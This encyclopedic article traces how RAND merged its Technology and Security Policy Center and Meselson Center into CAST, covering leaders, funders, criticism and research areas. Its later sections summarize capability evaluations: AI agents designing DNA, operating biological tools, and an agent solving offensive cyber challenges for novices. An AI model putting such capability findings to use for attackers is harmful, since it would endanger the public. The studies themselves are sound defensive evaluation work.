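# How RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center Became the Center on AI, Security, and Technology

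## The two RAND centers before the merger, to September 2025

The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) researches policy on artificial intelligence and biological threats. It belongs to RAND, a nonprofit, nonpartisan American research organization that dates from 1948 and advises governments on policy. RAND created CAST on October 1, 2025, by merging the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center. The Meselson Center had its own director and mission and produced RAND's 2024 study of how to protect AI models from theft, so the common description of CAST as a renamed TASP is incomplete.

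By the summer of 2025 RAND had about 2,025 staff and annual revenues of $435.8 million, according to its job notice *Technical AI Policy Associate*. Government agencies, international organizations and foundations sponsor most of its research, and gifts pay for work on subjects that RAND considers neglected. RAND called TASP and the Meselson Center the "inaugural centers" of its Global and Emerging Risks division. The division studies what RAND described in October 2024 as "the most consequential challenges to civilization and global security", which RAND now lists as AI, biological threats, a changing climate and strategic competition between states. Jim Mitre was the division's vice president before he became RAND's chief research officer (RAND, 2026).

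### The Technology and Security Policy Center

TASP existed by September 19, 2023, when Jeff Alstott testified as its director before a US Senate subcommittee on threats from advanced technologies. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites this testimony, using the name Center for Technology and Security Policy. Alstott was the center's founding director and had come to RAND from the White House in 2022, so the center probably began between his arrival and his testimony.

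Alstott had worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for an AI conference in Singapore. Before that, he managed research programs on AI, biosecurity and forecasting at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had worked at the same three bodies. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) describes him as a former director of IARPA who led White House policy on technology and national security until he took over RAND in July 2022.

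The SCAI biography gives TASP's purpose as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks". RAND's June 2025 job notice, *Research Lead, AI Biosecurity Evaluations*, presented TASP as a leader in research on how "high-consequence, dual-use technologies" affect "global competition and security". Dual-use technologies can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Another job notice that summer gave artificial intelligence and biotechnology as examples, so biology was part of TASP's stated work before the merger.

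Most of the center's work still concerned AI. RAND described two of the center's teams in a July 2025 notice. Technology Policy and Governance advised American and European officials on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. It produced both long studies and quick replies, such as a response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. The Geopolitics of AGI team studied what artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual work, would mean for national security. Its publications included *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. New recruits might also work on administrative law, China's AI industry, or contingency plans for an AI that its operators could no longer control.

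On the hardware side, the *Technical AI Policy Associate* was to build quantitative models and forecasts about export controls and AI chips, and to track the data centers, power supplies and chip factories that AI depends on. RAND preferred candidates who understood how limits on chip-making equipment affect what China can produce.

A fourth group, AI Capability Evaluations, tested frontier AI systems for abilities that matter to national security. In mid-2025 it was concentrating on whether language models and AI agents add to biological risk. In June, RAND was seeking a research lead to run this work, with more than five people and more than $7 million already secured. The team would start with threat models, which are detailed accounts of how someone might cause serious harm with biology and AI. It would then identify the steps at which an attacker would be likely to fail without AI, and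 design tests of whether an AI system helps with them. Finally, it would turn the results into advice for policymakers.

TASP also published on the subject a week before the merger. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney et al., 2025) summarized a workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, had held in Paris that February. Participants wanted regulators to move from broad scenarios to measurable thresholds, each with a response set in advance, because the risk often could not be fully estimated. TASP prepared the report with RAND's Frontiers of Technology Hub. The Meselson Center had no stated role, although the topic seems to fall well within its field.

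### The Meselson Center

The Meselson Center was operating by May 2024, and SecurityWeek interviewed its director, Sella Nevo, the following month. RAND's standard notice for the center's publications described it as "dedicated to reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies". The center was meant to combine policy and technical research so that policymakers could prevent large catastrophes, prepare for them, or limit the damage.

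RAND's fullest account of the center's research is a February 2025 job notice, *Biosecurity Research Resident*. A resident might evaluate AI-enabled biological tools, secure the biotechnology supply chain, or develop policy against extreme risks. Some of the work described in the notice does not require AI. As a sample of the center's output, RAND cited a report on nucleic acid synthesis screening, which checks that orders for custom-made DNA and RNA do not contain the makings of something dangerous. RAND also favored applicants who knew about protective equipment or about surveillance that can detect previously unknown pathogens.

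The same notice said the center worked on problems where "biosecurity, information security, and national security" meet. Information security is an odd item for a center on biological threats, but it points to the other half of the mission, "emerging technologies," a phrase broad enough to include AI. TASP's "dual-use technologies" likewise included biotechnology, so on paper the two remits overlapped almost completely. TASP's remit started from competition between states, while the Meselson Center's started from catastrophes and how to avert them.

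### "Securing AI Model Weights"

The clearest case of the overlap is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND (2024) published at the end of May 2024. Although the report is about computer security, the notice inside assigns the work to the Meselson Center. When Nevo discussed it on a podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the hosts introduced it as a report by his team. Alstott, the director of TASP, and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, now Irregular, were among its six authors.

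Model weights are the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned in training. Nevo and colleagues asked what it would take for an AI company to protect them from a range of attackers, up to the intelligence services of hostile states. RAND announced their report in a 2024 newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*.

They singled out the weights for two reasons. First, using a stolen model is much cheaper than making one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the data and the research. A thief with the weights avoids these expenses. He needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Second,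 the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or block than the theft of the architecture, which an engineer could memorize.

The team relied largely on expert judgment. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security, and with their help sorted attackers' operations into five categories of capacity. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes these as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-states, and identifies 38 distinct attack methods. The team included a method only if there was evidence of real use, if a majority of the experts who commented thought it was nascent but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened out of public view. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each category of attacker.

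The report uses this to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a benchmark of measures that a company can compare with its own. The SL3 benchmark, for example, covers the interfaces through which people and programs are allowed to access the weights. Most uses of a model do not require reading out the full weights, so a company can route access through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

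The feasibility scores are less precise than they look in a table, because they are rounded averages and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND acknowledged this, as well as sharp disagreements among the people it interviewed. The scheme was mainly useful as a common vocabulary. Several AI companies had by then promised to match their safeguards to the dangers of their models, but officials had no agreed way to judge how secure a given company was.

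### Fellows and funders

TASP also ran a training program, the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a 2025 listing on an effective altruism website, describes its aim as developing "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". Fellows did independent research under RAND mentors and could spend up to a day a week on work for RAND's clients. Anyone from an undergraduate to a mid-career professional could apply. The listing gives the usual term as one year, extendable by up to two years, but another version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* gives it as six months, renewable up to three years.

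Some of the program's fellows went on to do research at the center. Jeffrey Lee, a molecular biologist and former fellow, now designs tests of AI systems for biological risk at CAST, according to RAND. Others left, and RAND told applicants for jobs at TASP that alumni had gone to the National Security Council, Congress, the British and American AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. People moved on regularly because appointments were short, typically one year at TASP and three at the Meselson Center.

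Philanthropy paid for much of this. The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. (It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* noted.) One of its gifts to RAND was $6 million to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and Open Philanthropy reported that he allocated the money to TASP. The gift followed earlier support in July 2024 and was part of the donor's program on potential risks from advanced AI. The Meselson Center's funding is harder to trace. *Securing AI Model Weights* credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them, though it also commits RAND to disclosing who funds its published research.

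### The criticism of 2023 and 2024

By then, those donations had drawn RAND into a public argument. In December 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that RAND staff had helped shape the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October, and that RAND had taken large sums from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relayed the figure as more than $15 million. Politico also called Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Bordelon had a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees also worried that the organization had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas.

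RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that the organization exists to research critical topics of the day and then share the results.

That answers only part of the complaint. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted studied. He thought its influence came from the choice of subject. If enough money goes to research on catastrophic AI risk, think tanks will produce a great deal of it, and experts who would rather work on privacy or bias become reluctant to object in public. A funder can have that effect without changing any recommendations. The $6 million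 gift fits this account only in part, since Matheny, not the donor, chose TASP, but the money came from a program devoted to AI risk.

Leaders of the House Science Committee also wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology that December about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They named no recipients, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one, citing two people with knowledge of the situation. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership. The letter's footnotes listed a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. RAND's reports do go through a form of review; one of its own researchers and one from another Washington think tank reviewed *Securing AI Model Weights*.

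In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding that he explain RAND's role in the executive order. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported that it provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section requiring developers of powerful models to report to the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony of September 2023. The match is good evidence that TASP's ideas had reached the White House or were already current there, but it does not show who wrote the text. In much of the rest of the letter, Cruz accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media, based on work by other parts of the organization.

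The public record does not show that the dispute led to the merger. When RAND announced that it was combining TASP and the Meselson Center, it described the move as uniting policy analysis with technical expertise and did not mention its donors or the executive order.

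## The merger of October 2025 and the new statement of purpose

The merger took effect on October 1, 2025. RAND's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, so CAST began on the first day of fiscal 2026. That is the natural time to combine two departments' budgets, so the date is weak evidence of what prompted the decision. RAND announced the merger in the center's November newsletter.

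RAND announced in a single paragraph that TASP and the Meselson Center were "joining forces". It wrote that TASP had studied how technologies such as AI and biotechnology "change the global competition and threat environment", while the Meselson Center had concentrated on "reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies". Together they would "unite world-class policy analysis with leading technical expertise" to help decision-makers deal with global threats. Since the merger had already happened, the newsletter presented work from both centers, and RAND told readers to look for both centers' publications on a single CAST page from then on. RAND did not explain why it chose the new name or mention either director.

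Both centers already claimed to combine policy and technical work, which the merger was supposed to make possible. The stated reason for the merger suggests that one center had the policy analysts and the other had the technical experts. RAND came closest to saying this in a later job notice, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, which describes CAST as the merger of a center on AI policy (TASP) and a center on AI security and biosecurity (Meselson). But TASP was also testing AI systems for biological risk, and RAND told applicants for its technical posts that the team had experience "in both technical domains and policy development". RAND also advertised a combination of policy and technical research in the Meselson Center's standard notice.

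The overlap between the two centers' work seems a better explanation, though RAND has not given it as its reason.

No one at RAND appears to have offered a fuller account. When RAND (2026) announced a new head of the Global and Emerging Risks division in March, Matheny praised the appointee and did not discuss the merger. In July 2026, Nevo answered questions about CAST's work without mentioning the merger. Alstott was a guest on the technology policy podcast ChinaTalk two days after the merger took effect, but the introduction to the episode, *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking* (2025), still describes him as the founding director of TASP and does not mention a new center.

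### The change of director

Sella Nevo, who had led the Meselson Center, became the founding director of CAST. RAND was using that title by March 2026, in a notice for a senior AI security post. Nevo came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that applied machine learning to humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). His expertise is in information security, especially for advanced technology. His move from the Meselson Center suggests that CAST was more than TASP under a new name.

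It is harder to establish when Alstott left. He was TASP's founding director in April 2025, when, according to SCAI, he was also running a National Science Foundation program on technology forecasting and the returns on research spending. ChinaTalk gave him the same title in October, but he may no longer have been in charge, since hosts often record episodes and write introductions in advance, and people tend to keep the title "founding director" after they move on. RAND does not seem to have announced when or why he gave up the post. The post ended with TASP on October 1, 2025, so he cannot have held it after that, but he may have handed over his duties sooner.

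Alstott is not among the eight leaders of the center listed on RAND's *Staff* page in November 2026. Four of them run research. Bill Zito, the associate director, heads AI policy, and Erich Devendorf heads AI security. Henry Willis is responsible for biorisk and resilience, and Steph Guerra for AIxBio, RAND's term for work where AI and biotechnology overlap. The other leaders, apart from Nevo, work in operations.

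Within six months of the merger, both the center and the division above it had new heads. Mitre left the division to become RAND's chief research officer on January 12, 2026. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official who had been the division's deputy director since March 2025, took over the division on March 12.

### The layoffs of October 2025

Three weeks after the merger, RAND told the state of California that it would lay off 73 people at its Santa Monica headquarters, effective November 2. They were among 192 people it was laying off worldwide (Casuso, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*, 2025), almost a tenth of the roughly 2,025 staff RAND had reported in the summer. The Santa Monica cuts covered 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers and three engineers. Jeremy Rawitch, a RAND spokesman, said the organization was "returning to staffing levels of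 a few years ago".

RAND's accounts make an ordinary financial motive plausible. In the year to September 2025, its expenses rose by 17 percent, to $544 million, while revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Donations nearly tripled, to $97 million, but donors had restricted the use of about three quarters of that money. Excluding restricted funds, RAND finished the year about $13 million short, before smaller accounting adjustments. It also depended heavily on federal agencies, which supplied 92 percent of its American contract and grant revenue.

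Neither Casuso nor RAND connects the layoffs with the merger. Savings at the two centers look like an unlikely purpose of the merger, although the timing might suggest a link and combining centers is a common way to save on administration. TASP was still advertising for researchers in late November, in five cities including Santa Monica, and RAND later told applicants that the combined center had grown. Some of the 192 people may have worked at the two centers, but the list of job titles does not show whether any did.

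### The mission statements compared

CAST's current one-sentence mission, given in RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, is to do "cutting-edge research" on powerful technologies, "from artificial intelligence to biotechnology", in order "to shape policies that protect global security and advance the public good". The table compares its main phrases with those RAND used for the two earlier centers.

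| | TASP | Meselson Center | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "high-consequence, dual-use technologies" | "biological threats and emerging technologies" | "transformative, high-impact technologies" |
| Task | Work on the impact of these technologies | "reducing risks" | "to shape policies" |
| Stakes | "global competition and security" | Large catastrophes | "global security" and "the public good" |

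The most substantial change is that the new sentence keeps security but drops "competition", the starting point of TASP's remit. The division's structure may explain this. By March 2026, Global and Emerging Risks also contained a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and a China Research Center, as RAND noted when it appointed Chorev. In July 2025, a team inside TASP was working on the geopolitics of AGI. RAND has not said how that team and the later center are related, but the shared subject makes it likely that one grew out of the other. If so, some of TASP's work on rivalry between states ended up outside CAST, and the mission statement changed to reflect that. RAND as a whole is still interested in the subject, since the division still lists "intensified strategic competition" among its concerns.

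"Dual-use" also disappeared. The term implies that a technology can do harm, whereas "transformative" and "high-impact" are neutral or even flattering. At the top of CAST's page, RAND is more hopeful still and places the center "at the forefront of charting the path for a flourishing future". Neither of the old statements had anything like this. A few lines down, RAND also places the center at the forefront of "safeguarding the future", which is much closer to the Meselson Center's language of risk. Since the page includes both kinds of language, it would be a mistake to read the first line as a change of program.

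The "public good" is new to the center's mission, but RAND's accounts already describe the whole corporation as organized to do research "to advance the public interest". The phrase probably reflects RAND's standard language more than new thinking about AI.

The phrase "to shape policies" is more direct than TASP's statement of purpose, which described a subject of study. Shaping policy was not new. TASP had told applicants that the White House, government departments and the British and European authorities used its research, and the Meselson Center existed to help policymakers. Still, RAND had spent part of 2023 and 2024 answering complaints about its influence on AI policy, and it now openly states that influence is the center's aim.

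### Nevo's account of the center

RAND described the purpose at greater length in July 2026, in the introduction to its published questions and answers with Nevo. It repeated the aims of global security and the public good, and added that CAST works where emerging technologies meet national security. It made both aims more concrete by explaining that CAST is meant to encourage uses of AI that help people, such as cyber defense, and to keep AI from producing a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

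Cyberattacks do not appear in either old center's short statement or in CAST's one-sentence mission, but Nevo called them the most imminent risk, though perhaps not the worst. He thought AI models that could break into an entire business network, even when directed by someone with no skill, might become widely available within a year. He expected such abilities to favor attackers in the near term because defenders would need time to catch up. The emphasis fits his background, and the Meselson Center had already worked on information security.

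Asked about CAST's most important role, Nevo said it links the "tech, national security, and policy" communities. He argued that the center understands the technical side of AI and biotechnology and also has credibility with national security officials, a combination he considered rare. RAND gave a similar reason for the merger, to which Nevo added the national security community as a third party. He was assessing the center he directs, and he did not compare it with other organizations.

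Nevo said that CAST had been "pivotal in recent years" to American policy and to security at AI laboratories, although CAST was then less than ten months old. He also said that "our" AI evaluations had begun three years earlier, in 2023. He was evidently counting the earlier centers' work as CAST's own and treating the merger as a reorganization of something that already existed.

### What the new name shows

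The new name kept "Technology" and "Security" from TASP's name in reverse order, added "AI", and dropped "Policy" and "Meselson". By itself, the name change could suggest a turn from policy to technical work and from biology to AI.

The rest of the evidence does not support that reading. Policy remains in the mission sentence, which also includes biotechnology. The associate director is the head of AI policy, and two of the four heads of research have biology in their remit. Of the four items in the newsletter that introduced the name, two concerned AI's effects on war and on the power grid, and the other two concerned biological tools that use AI and physical protection against pandemics. AI had already accounted for most of TASP's work, so the new name describes that half of the merger more accurately than the old one did.

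"Technology" may cover the center's work on biology, since AI is itself a technology and the word would be redundant if the center studied nothing else. But the word is vague, and few people who saw only the name would guess that the center also studies stockpiles of respirators. The Meselson name, presumably a tribute to Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had at least given informed readers a hint. The change therefore made the biological work less visible to outsiders, whether or not RAND intended this.

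RAND has not always been consistent about the name. In the announcement of Chorev's appointment, it wrote "Center for AI, Security, and Technology", with "for" instead of "on".

On November 26, 2025, eight weeks after the merger, the job site ClearanceJobs still showed a RAND notice for "Technical AI Policy Research Scientists" at the center under its old name, TASP. The notice was marked as posted that day and contained the old sentence about "global competition and security". Job sites often repost notices automatically, so this may mean only that no one at RAND had replaced the text. By March 2026 RAND was recruiting under the new name, with the new mission sentence.

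The old name remained in use outside RAND until at least February 2026, when the effective altruism website's listing for *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* still described the work as being in TASP's research areas and referred readers to TASP's homepage for other jobs. The listing carried a warning that an AI had generated its text, so it is poor evidence of what RAND was offering at the time. In a job notice for an associate director of operations that was online in June 2026, RAND itself still used the old names to explain the new one, describing CAST as the merger of TASP and the Meselson Center.

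## The center's research under the new name, October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2026 RAND listed eight research areas on CAST's page. RAND does not say which of the old centers each area came from, so the last column of the table is inferred from earlier job notices and publications.

| Research area | Subject | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysts | AI systems that can do CAST's own research faster and on a larger scale | New |
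| AI and energy | How much power AI needs, and what follows from that | TASP |
| AIxBio | Capabilities and risks where AI meets biotechnology, and ways to prevent misuse | Both centers |
| AI security | Protecting frontier AI systems, and assessing what they can do in cyberattack and defense | Meselson Center |
| Bioresilience | Helping society withstand a catastrophic outbreak through early detection, containment and physical protection | Meselson Center |
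| Compute | The computing power that frontier AI requires, and how governments can use it as a lever on AI | TASP |
| Mirror biology | Avoiding "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants | Probably the Meselson Center |
| Technology policy and governance | Legal and policy options for carrying out technology strategies, including quick analysis for officials | TASP |

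TASP's share of the areas is the easiest to establish, because three of them match its governance team and its recruitment for work on chips and power supplies. RAND's 2026 job posting for an associate director of operations links AI security to the Meselson Center. That center's interest in protective equipment and pathogen surveillance matches the bioresilience area.

The origin of the mirror biology work is less certain. The notice lists *Policy Options to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* among the merged centers' main publications, and the subject clearly falls under biosecurity, but RAND does not say who started the work. The AIxBio work came from both TASP, which tested general AI models for biological risk, and the Meselson Center, which recruited people to evaluate specialized biological tools.

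"AI analysts" is the only research area with no visible predecessor. It changes how the center works more than what it studies, because the AI systems are supposed to carry out CAST's existing research.

### Staff and funding

By mid-2026 CAST had about 75 full-time staff, about ten of them in operations and administration, according to the same notice. RAND told applicants for a post leading the center's two AI security teams that the teams had at least 15 researchers. CAST also uses researchers from the rest of RAND and students from RAND's graduate school, who are not included in the total.

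Steph Guerra (AIxBio) and Erich Devendorf (AI security), two of the four research heads, each have a title that matches one area. Henry Willis presumably covers both bioresilience and mirror biology, which would leave energy, compute and governance to Bill Zito. None of the four titles obviously includes AI analysts.

According to RAND, donors pay for much of CAST's research, and CAST chooses many of its own projects. The donors seem to have changed little since the merger. In September 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) listed eight philanthropic supporters of a TASP project, including Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. All eight are on RAND's later list of supporters of the Global and Emerging Risks division, where Open Philanthropy appears under its new name, Coefficient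 Giving. That list covers the whole division, so it does not show how much any of them gives to CAST.

### Studies begun under the old centers

CAST's first newsletter included the study *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These tools are specialized programs that help scientists with tasks such as designing proteins, but some could also help someone develop a weapon.

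The researchers surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced. They assessed each tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility, and maturity. They rated 13 tools "red", a high priority for risk reduction, and 15 "amber", which called for case-by-case review. Many of the most dangerous tools were fully open source, so their developers could not easily withdraw them.

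The 13 red tools are nearly a quarter of those analyzed, but that figure is a poor guide to the proportion among biological tools in general, because the researchers selected the most capable ones. RAND recommended updating the index regularly because the ratings will go out of date.

*Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030* examined what prevents the American grid from supplying enough power for AI data centers. The team used published research and discussions with experts to identify 66 barriers in four groups: slow permits, costly procedures for connecting to the grid, underused transmission lines, and a shortage of supplemental generation. The remedies included simpler federal permitting, incentives for technology that gets more out of existing lines, and backup generators that do not run on diesel.

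RAND estimated that these measures could free 92 to 297 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2030, enough to meet the expected demand from AI. Both figures depend on regulators and grid operators adopting the recommendations.

A third inherited study, on physical defenses against pandemics, may partly explain CAST's interest in mirror life. One of its scenarios was a "saturating" pathogen, which spreads through the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. RAND describes the danger of mirror life in almost the same terms. The researchers recommended more work on safe structures where people could live for long periods during a saturating outbreak. For pathogens that spread quickly or silently from person to person, they recommended stockpiling respirators and air cleaners.

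### AI and biology, from TASP to Canary

The testing of AI systems for biological risk is the easiest work to follow across the merger. TASP's evaluation team, which had more than $7 million in June 2025, became part of CAST. By late 2025 the team had secured more than $10 million, and RAND was advertising for someone to run the team's biological work. The job's duties were much the same as before the merger, and the notice still included TASP's sentence about "global competition and security."

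Canary, RAND and METR's joint initiative to evaluate frontier AI, also began before CAST, which now operates it. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Canary's funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the total at about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. RAND presumably received most or all of the remaining $21 million, and the evaluation team's budget may include some of it.

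METR studies how well AI systems can act on their own, while RAND focuses on how people might misuse them. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the two organizations wanted to make it possible by 2027 to test any new AI system rigorously for safety before its release. They planned to develop better tests, run them on new systems and share the findings with researchers and governments. They had already evaluated models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

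In *Canary*, Jason Matheny calls the project RAND's first to assess frontier systems "while still in development". The 2027 goal is to be able to run such tests, but Canary cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model, so it still needs developers' cooperation or governments' support.

Much the same group of researchers worked on the published evaluations throughout. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at whether software could grade AI models' answers about laboratory work. They found that a model could give relevant instructions for common procedures, but that the automatic grader needed a more rigorous check before anyone relied on it. Six of the paper's seven researchers later worked on an early 2026 study by Brady and colleagues. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for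 benchtop synthesis* (2026), a post on a science blog, credits that study to CAST.

Brady and colleagues tested eight models as agents that could use software and carry out a series of steps. They asked the agents to design DNA for a benchtop machine that makes it to order. The models released before OpenAI's GPT-5 consistently made an error that would have ruined the result, while the newest ones reliably passed every check, including expert review. In a physical test, DNA that an agent had designed for a harmless fluorescent protein worked in bacteria. Four models refused every request involving a virus, but the team did not treat this as proof of effective protection because it had not seriously tried to get around the refusals.

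In June 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) examined the kind of tool that the Global Risk Index had surveyed. The index counted accessibility as part of a tool's risk, but many of these tools take expertise to use. If an AI agent can operate them for someone, that person needs less expertise. The researchers identify CAST as the center that did the work and thank the donors who supported it through the Audacious Project.

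They ran two kinds of test on seven frontier models. In the first, they asked the models which tool would suit a given task. Many models scored about 80 percent when the question only described a function, but all did worse when they had to choose a tool for a step in a realistic biological project. Refusals do not fully explain the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

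Second, the agents tried to operate two tools on simplified tasks. They often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time. Many failures occurred because the agents mishandled data or had trouble working without supervision. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. Models with private weights frequently refused the tasks, especially those involving viral proteins.

Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make it easier for nonexperts to use biological tools, and that the agents' ability to design things with these tools needs more specific testing. The tasks covered only the first stages of using a tool, so the results do not show that an agent could help someone through every step of making a weapon.

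In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together. They found that many tasks no longer helped distinguish one model from another. Recent progress was concentrated in the harder tasks, which researchers also expect to matter most for real risks. The study's five researchers had all worked on the June report, so the study very likely belongs to the same program.

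In July 2026, Sella Nevo summarized the evaluations' findings for RAND. He said that AI models "couldn't really do much" when the testing began, but could now work with remotely operated laboratories to design and make several potentially concerning products without human involvement. He added that they were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. This account goes further than the studies by Brady and Lee, and Nevo did not say which evaluation it came from. He thought the evaluations' effect on the field might matter more than any single result. RAND had advised companies and governments on how to evaluate open-source models, and had shown that tests with agents reveal abilities that other tests miss.

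### AI security and cyberattacks

CAST's work on AI security builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND says many frontier AI companies now use that report's security levels. CAST has since moved on to securing the buildings and computers that hold the models. Its two security teams study how to secure AI systems, build infrastructure and evaluate AI's abilities in cyberattacks.

When RAND asked Nevo to name an especially important recent study, he chose CAST's recommendations to the American government and frontier AI companies for data centers that could withstand attacks by even the most capable states. Such a state can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical intrusion and the recruitment of insiders, so defending against only one of these is not enough. Nevo said the advice had helped make critical AI systems more secure than ever, but he gave no examples of what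 anyone had built or changed.

RAND also studied how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Whether CAST conducted these studies is unconfirmed, although they fit the security teams' remit. Henri van Soest worked on them and on the electricity study in CAST's first newsletter, but this is weak evidence that CAST conducted them because it borrows researchers from across RAND.

The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task when they have access to AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, randomly assigned to work with or without AI, attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps.

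Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped with the attack as a whole. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

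By the time RAND published these results in May, they were out of date. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours and access to 2025 chatbots. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

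Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install the agent could now carry out such attacks. The inference is reasonable, but they ran the agent themselves and did not repeat the trial with novices. The simulated targets also lacked active defenders, which the researchers called for in future tests. Even so, the reversal within a few months is a problem for uplift studies in general, because a careful trial with human participants takes so long that the models in it may no longer represent the threat when the results appear.

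### International competition and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

Much of TASP's work on competition between states now belongs to a separate body, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. In September 2025, while still part of TASP, RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative published the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which it had commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagreed about what makes a race between the United States and China dangerous. Sarah Kreps thought the main danger was a long period in which each state was unsure of the other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argued that speed was the problem because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

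The initiative became a center some time after TASP closed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), published on October 14, 2025, still called it an initiative. The paper reported on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an American president. In the scenario, China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year, and an American company then claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself, but they disagreed about whether to race China or seek an understanding with it.

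RAND used the word "initiative" again on February 19, 2026, to introduce a webinar in *The Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd, 2026). RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), dated March 12, contains the earliest dated mention of the center. RAND may therefore have created the center in those three weeks, although it could have kept an older label in the webinar's introduction. RAND does not appear to have announced a founding date.

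The center is almost certainly the former initiative. Joel Predd, who helped edit the 2025 collection and ran the exercises, is now its director. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center studies the national security implications of AGI and has run hundreds of the same "Day After" games. It now operates directly within the Global and Emerging Risks division rather than within TASP, as the initiative did.

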